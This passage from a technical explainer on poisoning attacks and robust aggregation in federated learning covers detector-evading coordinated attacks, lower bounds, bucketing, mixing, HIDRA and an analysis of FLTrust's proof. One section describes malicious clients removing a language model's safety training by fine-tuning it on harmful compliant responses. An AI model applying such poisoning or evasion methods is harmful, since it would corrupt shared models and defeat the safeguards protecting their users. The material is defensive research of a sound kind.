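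Another detector, MUD-HoG, compares clients' gradients over both short and long periods. *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta et al., 2022) reports that it works with up to 47.5% malicious clients. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents an attack that evades it with 10% malicious clients.

In this attack, malicious clients first send their updates to a coordinating server, which keeps the last three rounds of them. The attacker knows which defence the real server uses, so the coordinator can generate many candidate updates and run a copy of the defence on each. It picks the candidate that gets the largest number of malicious clients classified as honest and honest clients classified as malicious. Because the coordinator has no access to honest updates, it uses its own clients' updates from before the manipulation as stand-ins.

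With 10% malicious clients, accuracy under MUD-HoG fell from 91% to 67% on MNIST and from 70% to 10% on CIFAR-10. The coordinator picks values three to four standard deviations from the estimated mean, far outside the range that A Little Is Enough uses. It can do so because it only has to get past one known detector.

Shaaban and colleagues' own defence, which resembles FLDetector but estimates a separate matrix for each client, detected their attack. The server then reconstructed honest updates from its records and restored accuracy from about 9% to 90%, using at most a twentieth of the resources needed for retraining. An attack as consistent from round to round as PoisonedFL would be a harder test for this kind of check.

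Other recent work tries to rely less on any one signal. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often flag honest clients as malicious, especially when backdoors and untargeted attacks occur together. In its method, SafeFL, the server generates a dataset to help assess the clients. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) presents FedMAST, which combines seven kinds of evidence, including a client's past updates, its trajectory and its momentum. FedMAST keeps updates from suspicious rounds out of its records so that an attacker cannot gradually train it to accept malicious behaviour. Its threat model assumes that the attacker cannot see those records or the detection thresholds.

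### Honest clients who push steadily

Client momentum exposes clients that deviate in the same direction round after round. Honest clients can also do this, such as a nurse who always types "nights" after "I'm on". Momentum averages out the differences in her updates that come from random sampling, but the differences that come from her job remain.

If half of $S^2$ comes from lasting differences of this kind, the honest spread falls only to $0.71S$, instead of $0.07S$, even with $\beta = 0.99$. The ten malicious clients can then each push by $0.71S$ without standing out, and move the average model by $14S$ in 100 rounds if nothing pulls it back. A tighter limit on each client's influence would also reduce the nurse's influence. Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem assumes identically distributed data, so it doesn't cover this case, and they describe robustness under heterogeneity as an open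 challenge.

FLDetector does not flag the nurse because her updates are predictable, but an attacker can make its updates equally predictable by computing them from an invented dataset. In the one-parameter example, a malicious client can send $2(w-9)$ in every round. If 40 clients favour $w = 1$ and ten send this gradient, plain averaging settles at $w = 2.6$, and the server's records are the same whether the ten are nurses or attackers.

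## What no aggregation rule can tell apart

An attacker's updates can exactly match those of unusual honest clients, so every aggregation rule has a minimum error, no matter how it combines the updates or how long it keeps records.

### Two cases with the same messages

Suppose 100 clients train a model with one parameter $x$. The value 0 best fits the data of 80 clients, so they send the gradient $x$. The value 1 best fits the data of the other 20, so they send $x - 1$. If everyone is honest, the best value of $x$ is the average, 0.2. But if the 20 are attackers who invented their data, the best value is 0.

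The server receives the same messages from the same clients in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The correct answer is 0.2 if everyone is honest and 0 if the 20 are malicious, so any answer is wrong by at least 0.1 in one of the cases. Plain averaging gives 0.2 and the median gives 0, so each is exactly right in one case and wrong by 0.2 in the other.

Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least 0.2. Having 80,000 clients on one side and 20,000 on the other doesn't help either. Keeping a record of each client also doesn't help here, because the same 20 clients send the same gradients throughout.

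The argument requires both cases to be plausible. If honest clients were known always to differ by less than 1, the server could identify the 20 as malicious. The unavoidable error therefore depends on how much honest clients might differ.

### The lower bound

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a general version. They measure heterogeneity by $\zeta^2$, a limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. For any training algorithm and any malicious share $\delta$, there is a problem on which the squared length of the true gradient at the final model is at least of order

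$$\delta\zeta^2 .$$

The toy example gives the same formula. If a share $\delta$ of clients favours a value at distance $a$ from everyone else's, the variance when all are honest is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)a^2$. The best compromise is wrong by $\delta a/2$ in both cases, and

$$\left(\frac{\delta a}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)} .$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ and $a = 1$, $\zeta^2$ is 0.16 and the error is 0.1, as before. If $\zeta^2$ stays the same, the error falls slowly as attackers become rarer, because a smaller group can favour a more distant value without raising the variance. With 1% of clients malicious, the error is still 0.02.

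Client momentum cannot bring the squared gradient below this bound, because lasting differences between clients do not average out over rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that momentum combined with a suitable aggregation rule reduces the squared gradient to order $\delta\zeta^2$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

They found that the error can avoid the bound and shrink to zero if the honest gradients differ from their mean by at most a fixed, small enough multiple of the mean's length. At the best model the mean is zero, so every honest gradient must be zero too, which means that one model suits every honest client. This can happen when a model has enough parameters to fit all the honest data. Honest updates then become more alike during training, so malicious ones stand out more.

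A single parameter cannot be both 0 and 1, but a large keyboard model could suggest "nights" to the nurse and "the" to the commuter if earlier words in their messages differed. It could also learn a backdoor on rare inputs, and a theorem about average loss does not rule out such a backdoor.

### Honest minorities and the mimic attack

Many robust rules protect against malicious minorities by ignoring minorities in general, including honest ones. If about half the clients hold the value +1 and the rest hold −1, the mean is near 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1.

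Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 honest clients and no attackers. They made each digit rarer than the one before and gave clients different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but the median reached only 80.4%, because the model had learned just the two or three most common digits. Computing each gradient from more examples solves this problem when clients have similar data, but not here, because a client with only 9s sends an unusual gradient however many 9s it uses.

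In their *mimic attack*, every malicious client copies the update of one chosen honest client, which makes honest minorities look even smaller. Suppose ten honest clients send +1, ten send −1, and five malicious clients copy one of the +1s. The honest mean is 0, but plain averaging gives 0.2 and the median is 1. If the server discards all identical updates, it also discards the honest original. The attacker must see that client's update before sending the copies, which may be hard in practice.

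The proposed remedy is *bucketing*. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, the variance among honest averages is half that among honest updates. But one malicious client spoils its whole group's average. With 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, groups of two give 13 averages, and up to 5 of these (38%) contain a malicious update.

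The table shows accuracy on MNIST when clients have different digits. The mimic attack used 5 malicious clients out of 25.

| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | Rare digits, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
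| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping hardly needs bucketing, because it shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them. With bucketing, Krum is the least accurate rule in both tests. The theorem on bucketing covers Krum only if fewer than a quarter of the averages contain a malicious update. Groups of two exceed that limit when 20% of clients are malicious.

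### How many malicious clients are too many

Even simple problems can violate a fixed limit on heterogeneity. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two clients whose gradients are $\theta$ and 0, where $\theta$ is the model's parameter. Each gradient lies $\theta/2$ from the mean, so the variance is $\theta^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed limit once $\theta$ is large enough.

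They therefore let the permitted heterogeneity grow with the honest mean gradient $\nabla L$:

$$\text{average of } \|\nabla L_i - \nabla L\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L\|^2 .$$

$G$ bounds the clients' disagreement at the best model, and $B$ controls how much more they may disagree elsewhere. The two-client example satisfies this with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

Researchers had assumed that a good enough rule could tolerate any malicious share below one half. Allouah and colleagues proved that when clients differ in this way, no algorithm can guarantee a limited error unless

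$$\delta < \frac{1}{2 + B^2} .$$

The limit is 1/2 for $B^2 = 0$, 1/3 for $B^2 = 1$, 1/4 for $B^2 = 2$ and 1/10 for $B^2 = 8$.

A simplified version of the proof has 100 clients. 25 send gradients that pull the parameter toward 0, 25 send gradients that pull it toward some number $z$, and 50 always send a zero gradient. The attacker controls one of the two groups of 25, and the right answer is the value the other group pulls toward. The server cannot tell which group is honest, and $z$ can be arbitrarily large. Although 75 of the clients are honest, 50 of those send only zero gradients, which don't help the server choose between 0 and $z$.

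In either case, a third of the 75 honest clients have some gradient $g$ and the rest have zero. The mean is $g/3$, and the average squared distance from it is $2g^2/9$, which is twice the mean squared. So $B^2 = 2$, and the formula gives a limit of exactly 25%. (In the full proof, the indifferent clients have a very weak preference, which the theorem's other conditions require.)

Below this limit, the unavoidable excess loss is at least

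$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-(2+B^2)\,\delta}\cdot G^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ again measures how quickly the gradient grows with distance from the best model. With 20% malicious clients, the middle factor is 1/3 for $B = 0$, 1 for $B^2 = 2$ and 10 for $B^2 = 2.9$.

In an experiment, ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and one to nine malicious clients sent reversed updates. Four robust rules all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. This fits $B^2 = 2$ but doesn't confirm it, because a rule can fail below the theoretical limit.

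### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Several of the same researchers had already proposed a way to improve existing rules. In *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), the server replaces each update with the average of the $n - m$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. As before, $n$ is the number of clients and $m$ the number of malicious ones.

In the earlier example, the seven updates were 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 100, and the 100 came from the one malicious client. Each honest update's six nearest neighbours, counting itself, are the six honest updates, so all six become 4.7, the honest mean. The malicious 100 becomes 21.2. The median is now 4.7 instead of 5.

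Mixing uses all the honest updates, whereas Krum keeps only one. But mixing cannot solve the problem of the 80 clients at 0 and the 20 at 1. If the server prepares for 20 malicious clients, mixing leaves the zeros at 0 and changes the ones to 0.25, so the median is still 0.

To compare rules, Allouah and colleagues use a coefficient $\kappa$. A rule has coefficient $\kappa$ if its squared error is never more than $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. No rule can have a coefficient below

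$$\frac{\delta}{1 - 2\delta} .$$

The same 100 clients show why. The 80 zeros might be all the honest updates, with no variance, so the rule must return 0. But the honest updates might be the 20 ones and 60 of the zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. Returning 0 would then give a squared error of 0.0625, which is a third of the variance, as the formula gives for $\delta = 0.2$.

For Krum and the median, the proven $\kappa$ stays near 1, ignoring constants, even when malicious clients are very rare. Mixing reduces it to at most

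$$\frac{8\delta}{1-\delta}\,(\kappa + 1),$$

which shrinks in proportion to $\delta$. With a fixed limit on heterogeneity, the error of training then matches the lower bound up to a constant.

The constant affects how many malicious clients a rule can tolerate. The convergence theorem in *Robust Distributed Learning* requires $\kappa B^2 < 1$. With 10% malicious clients, the formula for mixing cannot give a $\kappa$ below 1, so the guarantee only covers $B^2 < 1$. The impossibility result starts at $B^2 = 8$. For $B^2$ between 1 and 8, these theorems neither guarantee that mixing works nor prove that it can't.

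The MNIST tests used 17 clients with very different data, 4 of them malicious. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks, including the mimic attack and A Little Is Enough. Without attackers, accuracy was 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
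| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is based on the best accuracy reached at any point in training. Even so, mixing lost at least about 20 percentage points against the worst attack. Bucketing made the geometric median's worst result worse, perhaps because random grouping sometimes spreads the malicious clients over too many groups.

### Small errors in a million parameters

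Rules that treat each parameter separately are also vulnerable to small shifts spread across many parameters. If an attacker shifts each of $d$ parameters by a small amount $e$, the whole model moves a distance of $e\sqrt{d}$. With a million parameters, shifts of 0.1 move the model a distance of 100.

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) lists this $\sqrt{d}$ factor for the median, trimmed mean and geometric median, comparing the error with the largest variance of the honest updates in any one direction. The factor does not appear in the bounds for nearest-neighbour mixing because they compare the error with the total variance, which itself grows with the number of parameters.

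*Robust mean estimators* avoid the extra factor by handling all directions together. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most. If the variance there is higher than honest updates should produce, the server gives less weight to updates far out in that direction, then repeats the check. This requires knowing in advance how much honest updates should vary.

Suppose a share $\delta$ of updates lies at distance $D$ from the honest mean. That alone creates a variance of $\delta(1-\delta)D^2$ in the direction of the attack. If the server allows at most $v$, the attacker can move the average by no more than

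$$\delta D \le \sqrt{\frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}} ,$$

which is half of $\sqrt{v}$ for 20% malicious clients. The attacker's total shift is itself a movement in one direction, so this limits its whole length, however many parameters it involves.

The improvement is smaller when there are few clients. The updates of 100 clients can vary in at most 99 directions, so at least one direction has at least 1/99 of the total variance, and $\sqrt{v}$ is at least about a tenth of the honest spread $S$. The error can therefore be about ten times smaller than one of order $S$, but not the thousand times smaller that $\sqrt{d}$ might suggest for a million parameters.

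Finding the exact direction of greatest variance takes time proportional to $d^3$. Choudhary and colleagues estimate 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, which implies almost five years for a million. Practical versions therefore split each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters and process each chunk separately.

Their attack, HIDRA, exploits this split. In every chunk, the malicious clients push against the honest mean until the variance is just below the server's threshold. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared chunk errors, so 1,700 equal errors produce a total about 41 times as large as one. This brings back the $\sqrt{d}$ growth that the estimators were designed to avoid.

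HIDRA reduced accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7% when 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the defence was the filtering estimator. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 62 percentage points when the attacker knew every honest update and by 26 when it knew only its own clients' updates. Earlier attacks reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. All clients had similar data, so the attack did not depend on heterogeneity. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a defence built against HIDRA could detect its pattern.

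They argue that the computing problem is fundamental because, for some sets of updates, a fast robust estimator could also quickly find the direction of greatest variance. But they mention approximate methods that take time proportional to $n^2d$. For 100 clients and a million parameters, that is around $10^{10}$ steps instead of $10^{18}$. The problem therefore looks much less serious for a group of hospitals than for a system that combines updates from many thousands of phones at once.

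### When plain averaging does better

Plain averaging keeps the updates of honest minorities, but it also lets a single malicious client replace the model. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a weaker attacker that can change only the labels of its training examples and otherwise trains as prescribed. One example is a group of users who mark spam as legitimate email.

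Changing a label can change a gradient by only a bounded amount. In softmax regression (logistic regression for several classes), an example's gradient is at most twice as long as the example itself, whatever its label. If poisoned gradients lie at most $A$ from the honest mean, they move the average by at most $\delta A$, and the squared gradient at the end of training is of order $\delta^2A^2$.

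Peng and colleagues compare this with a lower bound that holds for every rule that does not know which clients are honest:

$$\delta^2\min(A^2, \xi^2),$$

where $\xi$ is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest mean. (The bound contains $\delta^2$ instead of $\delta$ because $\xi$ limits every honest client. A very small group can no longer favour a very distant value.) If each client has only one class of data, $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size, so no rule can beat plain averaging by more than a constant factor.

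When the malicious share is small, the bound Peng and colleagues list for trimmed mean is of the same order as the bound for averaging, so the theory alone does not show that averaging is better. In their experiments, one of ten clients had poisoned labels. When each honest client held a single class, averaging was the most accurate method on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. When clients were similar, averaging was clearly less accurate than the robust rules in softmax regression on MNIST. They recommend averaging when clients differ greatly or when poisoned gradients are no more unusual than honest ones.

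That advice is safe only if malicious clients train as prescribed. A server could enforce a similar limit on any attacker by clipping updates before averaging them.

Yu and Fang (2026), in *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*, also study data poisoning. They consider many clients with too few examples each to recognise poisoned data alone, but enough in total to learn the task. Their mechanism has the clients work together to detect those with poisoned data. For $K$ clients with $N$ examples each, the loss caused by the attack is at most of order

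$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{V}{KN}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model is, and $\gamma$ describes how similar the clients' data are. If all clients draw their data from the same distribution, the term with $\gamma$ disappears.

With 10,000 clients, 100 examples each and $V = 1{,}000$, the last two terms are 0.1 and 0.03. Adding clients reduces only the second. The first remains because a client with few examples can look unusual by chance, and the term with $\gamma$ remains because honest clients differ. Yu and Fang proved a lower bound that their mechanism matches as the number of clients grows without limit. This is consistent with the toy example, in which adding clients does not reduce the error. The stated rates do not include the share of malicious clients, so they can't be compared directly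 with $\delta\zeta^2$.

### Harmful examples in language-model training

Companies and other organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model on examples of instructions and good responses. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) showed that malicious clients can remove the model's safety training by training as prescribed, but on harmful requests paired with responses that comply.

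An attacker can easily get the examples. Public datasets built to make models safer include responses labelled as unsafe, and another language model can write new ones.

Ye and colleagues think the attack is hard to detect because harmful and ordinary examples train the model in much the same behavior, answering directly and in detail without refusing. An honest client whose data contain only ordinary questions and full answers would push the model in a similar direction. The server can detect that both clients' updates make the model more likely to answer, but not which questions each client trained on.

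The attack reduced the models' safety scores by up to 70%. Six existing defences, which compare or combine the clients' models, recovered at most 4 percentage points.

Ye and colleagues' own defence repairs the model after the updates are combined, without trying to identify malicious clients. The server briefly fine-tunes the model on its own examples, which pair harmful requests with safe responses and ordinary requests with helpful ones. A language model, even the one being repaired, can generate these examples. This recovered up to 69 points, and the repaired model was sometimes safer than one trained without attackers.

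The defence works because the server already knows how the model should respond to harmful requests and does not have to infer it from the clients. That knowledge would be less useful against a backdoor with a secret trigger, since the server would not know which examples to include.

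## FLTrust: judging updates against the server's own data

Ye and colleagues could repair their language model because the server had information that did not come from the clients. FLTrust uses such information in every round of training. The server collects its own small set of clean examples, called the *root dataset*, and compares each client's update with the update it computes from this data.

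The argument about the 80 clients at 0 and the 20 at 1 assumes that the server learns about the data only from the clients, so it doesn't apply when the server has its own data. With a fair sample, the server could tell whether the 20 clients were honest. About a fifth of the sample would favour 1 if they were, and none of it would if they had invented their data.

FLTrust uses a root dataset of about 100 examples, few enough for a company to collect and label by hand. For digit recognition, the company could hire workers to label images. For a keyboard, it could ask its own employees to type, as Google did for Gboard.

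### How the server scores an update

In each round, the server trains the current global model on the root dataset, just as a client would, and obtains its own update $g_0$. For each client's update $g_i$, it computes the cosine of the angle between the two,

$$c_i = \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The client's *trust score* is $c_i$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. The server then stretches or shrinks every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights:

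$$g = \frac{\sum_i \max(c_i, 0)\,\dfrac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i}{\sum_j \max(c_j, 0)} .$$

Finally, it adds $\alpha g$ to the global model, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. It does not weight updates by the size of each client's dataset, so a malicious client gains nothing by exaggerating that size.

If the server's own update in the toy example is $(0.3, 0.1)$, the honest updates of A, B and C have trust scores of 0.71, 1.00 and 0.71. A's model-replacement vector $(-20.6, 19.5)$ has a negative cosine with the server's update, so it scores zero. A's reversed update $(-0.2, 0.1)$, which clipping would leave unchanged, also has a negative cosine and scores zero. The update $(-0.12, 0.54)$, which changed the answer on a rare input despite clipping, has a cosine of 0.10. It gets about 6% of the weight in the average, which is too little to change that answer in one round.

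### Agreement with the server earns weight

A high trust score means only that an update resembles the server's. Suppose 80 honest clients send updates with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the server's, and 20 malicious clients send updates with a similarity of 0.6. The honest scores add up to 16 and the malicious scores to 12, so the malicious clients get 12/28, or about 43%, of the weight despite being only a fifth of the clients.

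A malicious update with a cosine of 0.6 has 60% of its length along the server's update. By Pythagoras, the other 80% can go in any direction at right angles to it. If all 20 attackers choose the same direction, they move the average that way by 43% of 0.8, or about a third of the length of $g_0$. Had the server only clipped all updates to that length and weighted them equally, the attackers could have moved the average by at most a fifth of it. (A cosine of 0.6 is almost exactly the best choice for this attack. With a lower one the attackers lose too much weight, and with a higher one they have too little length left for the harmful direction.)

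The server would have trouble noticing the attack. The average has 20% of its length along $g_0$ without the attackers and 37% with them, so the model improves faster on the root data during the attack, at least at first.

Honest clients can score as low as 0.2 because updates from small datasets are noisy. Suppose every update, including the server's, is the sum of a common part and unrelated noise twice as long. Any two updates then have a cosine of 0.2. An attacker can average the honest updates of its 20 clients, which removes most of their noise, and get a cosine of about 0.41. If all 20 clients send that average, they have a third of the weight, though what they send is not yet harmful. To exceed 0.45, the attacker would need to know something about the noise in the server's update, for example by obtaining some of the root data.

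### The convergence theorem

Cao and colleagues prove a theorem for "an arbitrary number of malicious clients". It has three main assumptions:

- The loss is strongly convex and smooth, which means that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some $\mu > 0$ and at most some $L$. This excludes the neural networks in most of their experiments.
- The clients' data and the root data are independent samples from one distribution. This excludes heterogeneity, so the nurse and the commuter cannot both be clients.
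- Each client takes a single training step per round.

There are also technical conditions on how much gradients vary between examples. With high probability, the distance between the model after $t$ rounds and the best model $w^*$ is then at most

$$\|w_t - w^*\| \le q^{\,t}\,\|w_0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\,\alpha\,\Delta_1}{1-q},$$

$$q = \sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 2\alpha L + 24\,\alpha\,\Delta_2 .$$

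$\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ bound the error in the server's gradient and shrink as the root dataset grows. If $q$ is below 1, the model ends up within a fixed distance of the best one. The paper does not check whether any loss function meets this condition.

### Checking the theorem

The proof sets the learning rate to $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, so the term $2\alpha L$ equals $\mu/L$. Even with unlimited root data, which makes $\Delta_2$ zero,

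$$q = \sqrt{1-\frac{k^2}{4}} + k, \qquad k = \frac{\mu}{L} .$$

For $q$ to be below 1, the square root would have to be less than $1-k$. Squaring both sides gives $1 - k^2/4 < 1 - 2k + k^2$, which simplifies to $k > 1.6$. But $k$ is never more than 1, because the smallest curvature cannot exceed the largest. So $q$ is always above 1 and the bound grows with every round. With $k = 0.1$, $q$ is 1.099, and after 100 rounds the first term is about 12,000 times the initial distance. The second term becomes negative, so the formula does not make sense as a bound.

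Changing the learning rate $\alpha$ does not help. The true gradient at $w$ has length at most $L\|w - w^*\|$, so one gradient step can shorten the distance to $w^*$ by at most a fraction $\alpha L$. The proof adds $2\alpha L$ for the difference between the true gradient and the server's average, so $q$ is at least $1 - \alpha L + 2\alpha L = 1 + \alpha L$ for any $\alpha$.

The trouble starts in the proof's first lemma, which bounds the distance between the aggregate $g$ and the true gradient $\nabla F$ (with signs chosen so that all updates are gradients):

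$$\|g - \nabla F\| \le 3\,\|g_0 - \nabla F\| + 2\,\|\nabla F\| .$$

If the server's gradient is perfect, the first term is zero, but the bound still allows $g$ to differ from the true gradient by twice the true gradient's length. This allows $g = -\nabla F$, which would move the model in exactly the wrong direction. FLTrust would never accept such an update, but the lemma relies only on the fact that two vectors no longer than $g_0$ are at most $2\|g_0\|$ apart, whatever their directions. The trust scores, which are the main idea of the method, therefore don't affect the bound.

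Since $g$ is no longer than $g_0$ and lies less than 90 degrees from it, the two are at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|g_0\|$ apart. Using this improves the bound, but the bound still fails because $q$ is at least $1 + 0.41\alpha L$.

No proof could guarantee convergence for an arbitrary number of malicious clients. Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss $\|w\|^2/2$, so the true gradient is $w$, and the server computes this gradient exactly. If all clients are malicious, they can all send the same update, almost at right angles to $w$, with a cosine of 0.01. Their scores are tiny but equal, so the server adopts their update at full length. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model spirals slowly away from the best parameters, and its distance from them grows by 0.4% per round, or about 49% over 100 rounds.

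### How much the root data can reveal

The theorem would require a lot of root data even if $q$ were below 1. Its error term contains

$$\Delta_1 = \sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2}{|D_0|}}\,\sqrt{d\ln 6 + \ln(3/\delta)},$$

where $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples, $d$ the number of parameters, $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure, and $\sigma_1$ a measure of how much the gradient of one example varies in any single direction. With 100,000 parameters and 100 examples, $\Delta_1$ is about $60\sigma_1$, and the bound multiplies it by at least a further $12\alpha$.

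This weakness affects the method as well as the proof. If gradients varied by $\sigma_1$ independently in every direction, the average over 100 examples would typically lie about $32\sigma_1$ from the true gradient. Real gradients vary much more in some directions than in others, so the error may be far smaller. Halving it still takes four times as many examples.

### What the rule does guarantee

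If at least one client has a positive score, the aggregate is no longer than the server's update $g_0$ and has a positive inner product with it. In one round, the attackers therefore can't move the model by more than $\alpha\|g_0\|$ or in the direction opposite to $g_0$.

A stronger guarantee holds if enough clients are honest. The share of $g$ that lies along $g_0$ is $\sum c_i^2/\sum c_i$, where the sums include only positive cosines $c_i$. This share is at least the average trust score of all clients. If 80 honest clients each have a trust score of 0.2 and the other 20 clients are malicious, the average score, and therefore the share, is at least 0.16, whatever the malicious clients send.

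This is enough for a convergence argument if the server's gradient is exact. Suppose the average score never falls below $c$ and the server uses a learning rate of $c/L$. The standard bound for smooth functions shows that each round then multiplies the excess loss by at most

$$1 - c^2\,\frac{\mu}{L} .$$

With $c = 0.16$ and $\mu/L = 0.1$, the excess loss halves at least once every 270 rounds or so. Honest training on the exact gradient would halve it in about 7 rounds. The guarantee is weak, but its bound on the excess loss shrinks as training continues, unlike the original bound.

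A real root dataset gives an inexact gradient. With a small enough learning rate, the loss is still certain to fall if the error in $g_0$ is less than $c$ times the length of $g_0$. In the example where every update contains noise twice as long as its common part, the error is 89% of the length of $g_0$, above the permitted 16%. If all this noise comes from sampling, the server needs about 31 times as many examples to meet the condition, or 3,100 instead of 100. As with Krum, the condition becomes harder to meet near the end of training.

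None of this limits an update in directions perpendicular to $g_0$, and a backdoor may need only those directions if its trigger does not appear in the root data.

### Results with 100 root examples

The experiments were much more encouraging than the theory. Cao and colleagues used 100 root examples and made 20% of the clients malicious. The six tests included two versions of MNIST, one in which clients had similar data and one in which half of each digit's examples went to a tenth of the clients. They also included HAR, which contains movement data from 30 people's phones, and CH-MNIST, which contains images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer.

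The table shows the share of test examples that each model misclassified. The adaptive attack was designed against FLTrust.

| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | Trimmed mean, adaptive attack | Median, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar clients | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, different clients | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
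| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Across all the untargeted attacks, FLTrust's error was at most 0.04 higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. Under FLTrust, a backdoor planted with scaled-up updates succeeded at most 3% of the time, compared with 96% under trimmed mean on CIFAR-10. FLTrust still did about as well as unattacked averaging when 40% to 60% of the clients, depending on the dataset, used the adaptive attack.

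FLTrust still depends on the clients' updates for much of its accuracy. On MNIST with different clients, a model trained only on the 100 root examples had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for FLTrust.

Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on this dataset. Keeping negative cosines as negative weights raised the error to 0.28 without an attack and to 0.90 or more under every attack. Leaving the updates at their original lengths barely affected the error unless the attacker scaled its updates up, which raised the error to 0.94. Shortening long updates without lengthening short ones gave errors of 0.06 in every test, almost as good as the full method. The rescaling therefore seems to help mainly by clipping long updates to a limit that the server can calculate from its own data.

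One variant of FLTrust also includes the server's own update in the average, with a trust score of 1. It did slightly worse than FLTrust under most attacks and failed under the adaptive one, with an error of 0.94.

The adaptive attack was weaker than its full knowledge of the system suggests. Each malicious client starts from an older attack and tries random changes to the direction of its update for 100 steps per round, following those that push the aggregate further the wrong way. The digit network has more than 100,000 parameters, so 100 random directions cover very little of what an attacker could send. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

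### When the root data are skewed

In those experiments, the root dataset was a random sample of the same data that the clients held. A company that collects root data from its employees would not get a random sample of its customers' data. To simulate this bias, Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the root examples from a single class. The table shows the error on MNIST when clients had similar data. A 10% share is balanced because MNIST has ten digits.

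| Share of root data from one digit | No attack | Krum attack | Trim attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Minghong Fang and colleagues designed the Krum attack against Krum and the Trim attack against the trimmed mean and median. Between 40% and 60%, the error under the Krum attack rises from 0.07 to 0.89. Without an attack, it rises only from 0.04 to 0.05, so an operator who tested the system when no one was attacking it would see almost no sign that the defence had stopped working.

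On a set of shopping records, Mouri and colleagues found a more gradual decline. As the share from one class rose from 10% to 90%, FLTrust's accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 60.2%, and the further loss caused by their XFED attack grew from 8.8 to 17.1 percentage points.

A skewed root dataset weakens FLTrust by changing which updates get high trust scores. If office workers supply a keyboard's root data, the server's update makes "the" more likely after "I'm on". The nurse's honest update makes it less likely, so its cosine similarity with the server's update may be negative, which would make her trust score zero. An attacker who knows roughly what office workers type can match the server's update on common phrases and use the rest of its own update for something else. As honest clients' scores fall, the attacker's share of the total weight rises even if its own score stays the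 same.

A small root dataset has a similar effect, even if it is balanced on average. The server's update then reflects chance features of 100 examples, and honest clients' updates agree with it less because their data have different chance features. In tests on MNIST, using more than 100 root examples lowered the errors slightly. A larger root dataset would not help the nurse, however, if the added examples were also office workers' messages.

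### Later attacks on FLTrust

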